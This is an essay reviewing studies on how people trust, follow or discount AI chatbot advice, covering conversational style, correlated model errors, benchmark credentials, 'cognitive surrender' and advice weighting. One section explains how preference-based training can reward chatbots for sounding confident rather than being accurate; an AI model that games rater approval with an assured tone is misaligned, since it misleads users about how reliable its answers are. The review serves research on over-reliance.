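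A friendly, conversational manner can also make false statements more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar report a preregistered experiment with 477 people who thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants found the conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation weakening people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

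The experiment also tested a tool for checking the answer. One group had no tool, one saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and one could click the button or ignore it. The icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who could ignore it clicked it.

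People who choose to click may already be more suspicious than those who don't, which would exaggerate the button's effect in a comparison between them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that some users always check a chatbot's answers and others never do. The group that had to click gives a fairer test, because everyone in it checked. Every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so it cannot show whether a conversational style also helps people accept true health advice that they would otherwise reject. Consistent with Liao and Sundar's result, Yazan and colleagues found that a warm chatbot led people to agree more with its incorrect answers.

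Moral advice is a harder case because nobody can look up the right answer. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked 900 raters to compare GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier part of the research, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, though by small margins.

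The word "perceived" in the paper's title matters, because raters who call a piece of advice correct may mean only that they agree with it or like how it is written. The same problem arises in an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 American adults rated moral judgements by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which, and preferred GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style and notes that the human answers came from university undergraduates. Dillion and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss as a product of weak human answers, because Appiah is a much stronger opponent than an undergraduate. It shows that GPT-4o could write advice the public rated above an expert's, but more raters would not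 settle whether the advice was better.

### How training can reward an assured tone

An assured tone can arise without anybody deciding that a chatbot should sound like an expert. Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. In one common method, they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is:

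P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the chance rises as A's score pulls ahead.

Suppose raters see two versions of an answer about skipped heartbeats. One says they are harmless, and the other says they are probably harmless but some cases need a test. The raters cannot check the medicine, and they choose the confident version 60% of the time. The scoring model best fits those choices by scoring the confident version about 0.4 points higher. If it learns a similar bonus from many such pairs, the chatbot can raise its scores by sounding confident on other subjects too, including ones where it is often wrong.

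The strength of this effect depends on what the raters know and what the developer asks of them. Raters who check answers against good sources will mark down a confident mistake. Developers can also reward a chatbot for admitting that it doesn't know, or for answers that a program can test. Still, Steyvers and colleagues' results make the worry plausible. Their participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length was no reason for confidence, and raters who cannot check an answer may do the same.

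The problem is older than AI. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that manner is an especially poor guide to expertise where people will pay a lot for the right manner, as lawyers do when they hire expert witnesses. Training AI on raters' preferences can have a similar result, because it rewards whatever manner the raters like.

### Agreement between models

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another in seconds, which is far easier than getting a second cardiologist's opinion. But as Goldman showed, a second opinion helps only if its source might have caught the first one's mistake. Otherwise, he points out, it is like a rumour. If four people repeat a story they all heard from the same neighbour, hearing it from all four is no better evidence than hearing it from one.

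Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice results from one set of 71 models and another of 349. In the smaller set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

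Models could agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, just as students who studied separately would fall for the same trick questions. Mistakes in the answer key could produce similar results, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marked as wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of numerical estimates and found that errors in the key were not the main source of the agreement. For the user, how often models agree on a wrong answer matters more than why they agree.

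Suppose two models each get 80% of four-choice questions right. If they erred independently and picked wrong answers at random, they would both be right on 64% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on just over 1%, so an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 72% and both wrong on 12%, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures. An answer they agree on is then right only 91% of the time. That is still better than relying on one model, but the chance of error is more than four times what a user would expect if he assumed the models were independent.

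The problem gets worse with more models. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At that level, averaging 30 models' estimates reduces error about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user counting votes could not tell which one.

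Asking the same model again may not help either. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models tested got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When models from two companies chose the same wrong answer, each also tended to repeat it when asked again.

Agreement among models is still useful evidence. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the most common answer among several models is right more often when their errors are less correlated, because the wrong answers then scatter. Even then, agreement can't reveal some errors, because every model gives the same wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though they may also be more careful in other ways. A patient who gets conflicting answers from two chatbots learns that at least one of them is wrong. If the chatbots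 agree, he learns less than he would from agreement between two cardiologists who had each read his heart tracing.

### Test scores as credentials

A chatbot has no medical degree, but its developer can publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking method. A high score resembles a board certificate, and in some ways it is better evidence, because a benchmark can include thousands of questions and outsiders can often rerun it. Goldman said that a certificate is only as good as the certifiers' knowledge. The value of a score is similarly limited by the quality of the questions and the marking.

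Researchers often use one AI model to mark another's answers, because human experts are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this practice and found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated models better than itself, because it did not recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A score produced this way therefore partly measures how often a model agrees with the judge, including when both are wrong.

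Users also have to judge how far a score applies to their own question. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes the mistake of inferring general competence from success at a narrow task. A system that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at finding rarer diseases, or do worse on patients unlike those in its training data. People make this inference because it often works with other people. A doctor who passes a hard exam on heart disease can usually tell when a patient has left out something important, even if the exam didn't test for it. A model with the same score may not be able to, so someone has to test that separately.

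DuVall considers a more personal credential, in which an expert reads a chatbot's answers in her field and vouches for them. He thinks this counts in the chatbot's favour but is too easily obtained to establish expertise. A microbiologist might approve a run of answers from someone who got all his opinions about microbiology from a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, but that wouldn't make him an expert. DuVall is right about this case, but mainly because a short run of correct answers could be luck. If a chatbot's answers kept passing the microbiologist's checks on hundreds of new questions, luck would no longer explain it, and a user would have good reason to rely on the chatbot for similar questions, whether or not it was called an expert.

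### Advice from something with no fee to earn

The chatbot seems to have less of a conflict of interest than Adams, who earns a fee for each procedure, while the chatbot earns nothing either way. Someone who suspects doctors of recommending treatments for the money might reasonably ask the chatbot.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, use the term "deferred trust" for when people who distrust other people turn to AI because they see it as more neutral or competent. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 imaginary situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on somebody. For each, the students chose whether to ask an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. In a group of nine mostly factual situations, they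 chose AI 74% of the time.

The researchers had also asked the students how much they already trusted each kind of adviser. They used a machine-learning method to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular, and found that lower trust in priests, peers and adults was associated with choosing it. But the predictions were weak, scoring 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper emphasises another measure, average precision, on which they scored between 0.86 and 0.88, but even random guesses score high on that measure when most people make the same choice, as they did here.

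Even a strong association would not show that distrust of people causes trust in AI. The researchers in the Colombian study only measured the students' trust and did not change it, so something else could explain both answers. The students also had to pick exactly one adviser, so anyone who avoided adults and peers was more likely to end up with AI by elimination. And a student can ask a chatbot about the light bulb without distrusting anybody. The study does make it worth running an experiment in which researchers show some participants, chosen at random, that a human adviser was biased, and then see whether they turn to AI more often than the rest.

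The chatbot is also less neutral than it appears. It has no interest in which treatment the patient gets, but the company behind it has commercial interests. DuVall notes that a developer could train a model to favour certain messages, and that models also pick up biases from human-written text. On most medical questions a developer has little to gain from one answer over another, which gives the chatbot a real advantage over Adams. But the developer does gain if users enjoy the answers and come back, and a pleasant, assured answer may do more to bring them back than an accurate but disappointing one. It would also lose users if it became known for mistakes, so it has a commercial reason to make the answers accurate too.

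It is hard for a user to judge chatbots by this kind of interest. The patient could compare Adams, who earns a fee, with Brook, who does not, but most companies that offer chatbots want people to keep using them. Goldman worried about a similar problem, a bias shared by a whole specialty. If every developer benefits from answers that users like, switching chatbots won't remove that influence.

### A track record the user rarely sees

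People also judge simple machines by track record, perhaps the best of Goldman's five sources. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that keeps finishing later than it estimated. Its owner soon learns to ignore the estimate because she can compare it with the time the machine stops. A chatbot's answers cover far more subjects, and the user never sees many of them tested. If the patient does nothing about his heart and feels fine a year later, he still doesn't know whether the advice was sound or he was lucky.

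A user could instead test the chatbot on something he already knows. Magnus calls this calibration. It works with most human sources because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the listener's does, but Magnus found that it can mislead with ChatGPT. He asked ChatGPT about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and got a fairly good answer. He then asked about a related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name, and got several paragraphs, many of them badly wrong. When he had asked about the thesis first, ChatGPT had correctly answered that it had no information. His earlier questions had apparently prompted it to produce an answer.

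Magnus used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may handle that thesis better. The general problem remains for any source that does well on common subjects and worse on rare ones, because a layperson is most likely to know the common subjects well enough to test. A patient who checks a chatbot on flu symptoms learns little about how it handles an unusual heart rhythm.

Magnus also doubts that a single figure for a chatbot's reliability would make sense, because the answers depend on the subject and on how the user phrases the question. He is right, but testers can measure how reliable a particular version is on a particular kind of question, just as medical researchers test a drug on a particular kind of patient. He also worries that developers keep changing their chatbots, sometimes without a major new release. This problem is harder to solve, because even a careful user may be relying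 on an earlier version's track record. The new version will often be better overall, but it may still be worse at the user's particular task.

Some users are much better placed to judge a chatbot's answers than the patient, who may ask about his heart only once. A programmer who asks for code can run it and may find out within minutes whether it works. After a few hundred requests, she has her own record of how well the chatbot does the kinds of task she cares about, and will probably notice if an update makes it worse at them.

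## How a ready answer ends doubt

A patient who asks a chatbot about his skipped heartbeats can't test the answer the way a programmer can test code, so whether he keeps asking depends partly on how the answer makes him feel. He will probably ask something else or call a doctor if it puzzles him, and stop asking if everything now seems to make sense.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

Because attention is scarce, people need a rough way to tell when they have thought enough about a question. Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* suggests that they often go by feel. They take confusion as a sign to carry on, and a sense of clarity, the feeling that goes with understanding something, as a sign that they can stop. The essay is about manipulation in general, and its main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use, not chatbots.

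The patient, for example, might worry because he doesn't know why his heart skips, and ask the chatbot. It replies that coffee, stress and poor sleep can all make the heart beat early. He remembers that he has slept badly since changing jobs and has been drinking more coffee to get through the day, so the explanation seems to fit. He now feels that he understands his heartbeat, and that feeling leads him to stop asking. The explanation may well be correct, but he would have felt much the same if the real cause had been a faulty valve.

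Nguyen separates this feeling from understanding itself. People who understand a subject can see how its facts connect, explain new cases and pass the explanation on, and they enjoy the ease of doing so. A system of ideas can give people this enjoyment without the understanding. A conspiracy theory, for example, gives its believers a quick explanation for almost anything, including why experts disagree with them. Someone who doesn't care whether the theory is true can keep adjusting it until it feels as clear as possible, which an honest teacher can't do.

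The effect can also arise without anyone intending it. Nguyen once worked at a university where his students' test scores fed automatically into official measures of teaching quality, first for his department and then for the whole university. He could see how each number supported the next and easily produce justifications his colleagues would accept, whether or not the students had learned much. Similarly, a developer that trains a chatbot on users' preferences could unintentionally make its explanations feel clearer than they should.

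Psychologists have tested a simpler, related feeling, the ease of taking something in. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach that suggests this is fairly sensible, because ease is a useful guide for anyone who meets more true statements than false ones. By the same reasoning, someone with a mostly accurate chatbot will usually be right to accept a clear answer. But the chatbot's mistakes may be just as easy to read as its correct answers, so ease won't help the user find them. In the baseline condition of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people did not check wrong AI answers significantly more often than right ones.

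Nguyen presents the idea that clarity leads people to stop inquiring as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and there must be exceptions. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper without data, describes people who keep researching because each answer raises new questions. A patient who reads that early heartbeats are usually harmless learns in the same sentence that they sometimes aren't, and may spend the evening reading about the exceptions. The paper also describes a problem closer to Nguyen's worry, in which a user mistakes the clarity of an answer for clarity in his own thinking.

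### Saying "I don't know" less often

If a ready answer ends doubt, people who have one should be less willing to suspend judgement by declining to answer when they don't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

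The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up. They wanted bad advice because people who stop saying "I don't know" when an AI system is usually right may simply have learned the answer. That explanation fails if the system is nearly always wrong.

In Study 1a, some of the 314 participants could send each question to the model and read its short reply before answering. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, while participants without this option declined 36%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers used prerecorded replies in Study 1b, which had 310 new participants. Anyone who asked for advice saw one of three replies. Participants declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

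The remaining experiments had 812, 843 and 853 participants and added payments based on accuracy. Some groups earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 2, everyone also rated their confidence after each question. The researchers suspected that these ratings had encouraged guessing, so they dropped them in Study 3, where they also reminded the paid groups of the payment rule at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as summaries now do in many search engines.

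| Group | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Unrequested AI advice reduced suspension of judgment about as much as advice people had to ask for. It also made people less accurate, so it must have led them to replace some right answers with wrong ones, as well as to answer questions they would otherwise have left open.

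Most unpaid participants seem to have copied the AI's replies. Two of the 18 recorded replies, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, at least partly matched the scoring key, so someone who copied everything would have scored about 11%, close to what the unpaid AI groups scored. The scoring probably exaggerates the harm a little, though. On a question about what a character drives, "a car" counted as correct, which anyone might guess, but the AI's answer, a Fiat 500, did not.

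Participants were more confident with AI but less accurate. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average without AI, which roughly matched their accuracy of 28%. With AI, they rated it at 76 and were right 10% of the time. Paid participants rated their confidence at 38 without AI and 74 with it.

Payment made people more careful about the AI, so they asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.4 when unpaid, and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in Study 3. In all three experiments, people with AI were also more accurate when paid. Even so, under the payment rule, paid participants in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

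Marcoccia and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that paying people would make them decline to answer more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed. In Study 3, payment raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the other two experiments gave no better support. AI lowered the rate by about the same amount whether or not people were paid. This is mildly encouraging, because it means people who see an AI answer still respond to the cost of being wrong, although very few of them decline to answer.

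Press coverage combined results from different studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that suspension fell from 44% to 3%, a result from Study 1b, and that confidence rose from 30 to 76, a result from Study 2. Its accuracy figures, 27% and 9%, are averages over the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4. No single group showed all three changes. Only Study 2 measured confidence, and suspension among its unpaid participants fell from 17% to 1%. The article also reported that payment raised suspension from 3% to 8%, but this compares unpaid people in Study 1b with paid people in Study 3. Within Study 3, payment raised suspension from 2% to 8%.

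### What changed in people's minds

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people lower their threshold for answering when they see a fluent reply. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and confidence rises. Suppose someone declines to answer whenever his confidence is below 20. If seeing the AI's answer raises his confidence above 20 on nearly every question, he will almost never decline, even though his rule hasn't changed. His mistake would then be overestimating how reliable the AI is.

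What might help depends on the cause. Someone who overrates the AI should go back to saying "I don't know" once they learn how often it is wrong about films. If the AI's answer has instead lowered their standard for what counts as knowing, that information may not be enough. The researchers list trust, fluency and seeing less downside to committing to an answer as possible causes, and leave it to future work to distinguish between them.

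AI advice can also create doubt. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received advice, supposedly from AI, that disagreed with their own judgement. The conflicting advice was linked to lower confidence, with a larger decline among those who rejected it. These people had a judgement of their own, whereas few people have a settled view about the turtle in *Momo*. A ready answer may end doubt most easily when a person has no competing view. That would be worrying, because people are also least able to notice mistakes on those questions.

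### Wrong answers to reasoning problems

Most people had no way to work out the answers to the film questions. Psychologists also use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of problems that anyone can solve with a little care but that are easy to get wrong when answering quickly. In a well-known example, which appears in *Reflective liberals and intuitive conservatives*, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

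In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave seven such problems to 1,372 participants across three preregistered experiments. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. They did not know that its instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

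In Study 1, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with one got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include the nearly half of problems on which participants never opened the chat. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Having more wrong answers than other participants did not significantly lower a person's confidence.

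Study 2 gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem they had to solve without AI, their accuracy was 33%, compared with 47% for people without a time limit. Among people with the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right but only 12% when it was wrong, so they rarely caught its errors.

In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after each problem whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were more selective and not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same participants received both.

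Shaw and Nave say that incentives and feedback reduced surrender without eliminating it. In one respect the improvement was smaller than the 42% suggests. People in the incentive group got 64% right on the problem they did without AI and 46% right when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 19 points, compared with about 12 points in the control group. The incentives had made people better at solving the problems themselves, so wrong chatbot answers could mislead more people who would otherwise have been right.

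In Study 1, participants who scored higher on a short test of reasoning were less likely to follow wrong advice. Those who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow it, and their odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. Across all the experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard also resisted wrong advice more. But people who reason well are more likely to know the right answer already, which makes a wrong one easier to reject. The researchers measured trust after the problems, so relying on the chatbot may have affected how much trust people reported.

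### Is it 73% or 80%?

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Orland (2026), in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, gave the figure as 73.2%. Both numbers are in Shaw and Nave's paper and measure nearly the same thing in different groups of people.

The 80% figure (79.8% in the paper) comes from Study 1 alone and is the share of wrong AI answers that participants followed when they had opened the chat. The 73.2% figure pools all the experiments, including the groups with incentives or a time limit. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and got the problem right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but made a different mistake the other 7.1%.

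Both figures cover only the problems on which participants opened the chat, and they often left it closed. In Study 1, they opened it on 53% of the problems for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such problems.

Even that overstates the harm the chatbot did, because the wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without AI got more than half the problems wrong. Many who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all the problems. If it had no effect when people didn't open the chat, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27 of every 100 problems where they did. That is still a large effect, but about a third of what the 80% figure suggests.

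### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, an older term for handing a particular task to a tool while continuing to direct the work. A patient who asks a chatbot to average a week of pulse readings, then considers what the average means, is offloading. If he asks whether he needs a doctor and simply does what it says, he has surrendered. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave compares offloading to using a calculator, which does the arithmetic while "human reasoning stays in charge".

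Surrender need not be a mistake. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice, especially in areas such as risk assessment. The term means accepting an answer without scrutinizing it, so someone who surrenders could end up with either a correct diagnosis or a wrong one.

The distinction is harder to measure than to define. Shaw and Nave counted people as surrendering if they followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and solved the problem. But someone who reached the wrong answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem on his own, then saw the chatbot agree, would count as having surrendered. Someone who copied a correct answer without reading the explanation would not be counted, because the measure covers only wrong answers. A better measure would record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer and whether they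 checked it afterwards.

Studies of students suggest that something like surrender also happens outside these experiments, though it is hard to measure there too. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described giving up their judgement over what AI was doing in their coursework and feeling disconnected from the work as a result. This came out only in open-ended answers and focus groups, not in the multiple-choice survey questions.

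*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a decline in how much students retain from mathematics problems as large-scale surrender, and points out that calculators and spreadsheets did not cause a similar decline. This interpretation is reasonable, but students could also learn less by offloading many small steps they needed to practise. The students' results alone wouldn't show whether they had stopped thinking about the problem as a whole.

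### From engineered errors to better systems

Both sets of experiments show that people often confidently accept a wrong answer from an AI system. They don't show that clarity is the reason, because neither team compared clear answers with confusing ones. Being told that a turtle is grey gives people little of the feeling of understanding that Nguyen describes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about human-like features, which Shaw and Nave did not test either. To test the effect of clarity, researchers could give people either a clear or a confusing version of the same wrong explanation and compare how many in each group stop looking further.

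The engineered errors also don't show that participants were being unreasonable, because participants didn't know the AI was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly to a tool with that error rate. But a researcher had put the tool in the survey, which is some reason to think it would help, and nobody told participants afterwards that it had been wrong about the turtle. Their average confidence of 76 would have been about right for a tool that got three in four questions right. The experiments show that people couldn't tell from the answers that this tool was much worse.

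The stakes were low in both cases, and a patient deciding whether to have a procedure has far more reason to check than someone who might lose 10 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether larger sums would have restored more doubt. But many everyday questions matter as little as the colour of a turtle, and the habits people form on them may carry over to questions about their health. Being careful also helps only if people can check the answer. The bat-and-ball problem takes a minute to check with a pencil, but film details are hard to verify from memory. Yazan and colleagues conclude from earlier research that over-reliance seems to persist even when people have web search alongside a chatbot.

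Step 3.5 Flash was also weak at these questions compared with other models available at the time. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. They had also told Step 3.5 Flash to answer briefly, which left little room for doubts or qualifications. When they asked Claude which animal was on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix*, it replied that the figurehead changes from book to book and asked which one they meant. Such a reply might keep a question open, but the experiments didn't test how people respond to one.

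Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether suspension of judgment would fall as far with an AI that is usually right. If it did, most of the fall would be welcome, because people would be replacing "I don't know" with a correct answer. They might catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, since research on older automated aids found that people check an aid less as they come to trust it. But they could still be better off overall because the AI would make fewer mistakes.

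In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. As a rough estimate, if people used it the same way whatever its overall accuracy, access would improve their average score once it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% of the problems right, compared with 46% alone. This average treats all mistakes as equally bad, which would be a poor assumption for medical advice. But people could have scored 90% by copying every answer, so with a chatbot that good, they would lose far more points by not opening it or rejecting its correct answers than by believing its mistakes.

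## When people discount AI advice

Shaw and Nave's participants often did not open a helpful chatbot or rejected its correct answers. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had seen people discount good advice from other people and from simple statistical formulas.

### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

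Logg, Minson and Moore reported a seemingly opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw another estimate and could revise their own. They moved further towards the other estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

Both findings can be true. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, which Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not. Most of Dietvorst's participants also chose between the algorithm and their own judgment, while Logg's mainly compared it with other people. Logg's participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate. A patient might therefore trust a chatbot more than a relative, but trust his own hunch more than either.

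It is reasonable to think less of an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, because the mistake is evidence about how good it is. Dietvorst's participants went wrong by choosing instead to rely on a person who made bigger mistakes.

### How far people move towards advice

Researchers usually measure the use of advice by how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

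Someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 137 has given the advice a weight of 0.37. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. So people discount advice in general, and they would probably discount an AI system's advice even if they had nothing against machines.

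Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much accuracy people lose through this habit. In two experiments, 89 people watched a cloud of dots for half a second and judged the direction in which some of them were moving together. They rated their confidence, saw an adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer, which counted as right if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction. They found out the correct answer every time and earned more for being accurate. Each person did 54 rounds with each of seven advisers.

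A program generated the artificial advisers' answers from each participant's own earlier results, so no language model or other AI system had looked at the dots. One adviser was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant and another 20 points less often. Others expressed more or less confidence, or had confidence that better or worse predicted whether they were right, and the last matched the participant on all these measures. The experiments therefore show how people combine their own opinion with that of an openly artificial adviser that gives none of the fluent explanations a chatbot would add.

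Because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, a sensible average weight for their advice was about 0.5. Participants gave it 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. The advice still helped, raising accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment. The most accurate adviser raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, but they were still 6 points less accurate than the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it every time.

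Zonca and colleagues also calculated the best answer a person could have given on each round with the information available. In the first experiment, participants fell 12 points short of this benchmark with the most accurate adviser and 4 points short with the one that matched them. The benchmark may be a little too demanding, because the researchers trained it on thousands of simulated advisers generated by the same program. It therefore reflected how such advisers tend to err, which participants didn't know at the start. But the comparison with copying the best adviser doesn't depend on the benchmark.

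Some arithmetic shows why discounting costs most when the adviser is good. Suppose a person's errors and an adviser's errors are independent and neither leans in one direction. Let *k* be the adviser's average squared error divided by the person's own. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the squared error that remains, as a share of what it was without advice, is:

(1 − *w*)² + *k* × *w*²

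If the adviser is equally good, *k* is 1. The best weight is 0.5, which leaves 50% of the error, and a weight of 0.36 leaves 54%, so the discounting hardly matters. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size, *k* is 0.25. The best weight is then 0.8, which leaves only 20% of the error, but a weight of 0.36 leaves 44%.

People could make this mistake because they don't realise how good the adviser is, so in the second experiment the researchers told participants beforehand how accurate they and each adviser were. Participants still finished 4 points below the most accurate adviser. A summary by the University of Milano-Bicocca compares this to telling oneself, a little too often, that the adviser usually knows more "but not in this particular case". But participants gave too much weight to advisers who sounded confident, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

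### Moral advice from a less trusted source

People can also rate an AI adviser below a human one and still follow its advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice favoring either the selfish or the altruistic choice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that a human philosopher had written it.

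Participants answered on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice, and the supposed source made no significant difference. Yet they rated the philosopher more reliable than the AI (58 versus 51 out of 100). They also rated him more trustworthy than the AI when the advice was altruistic. Raters in Dillion and colleagues' research preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to a philosopher's, so the label may affect people's opinion of an adviser more than their opinion of the advice.

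The experiment was too small to show that the two sources were equally persuasive. The uncertainty in the results suggests that one could have moved people about 10 points more than the other without the researchers detecting it.

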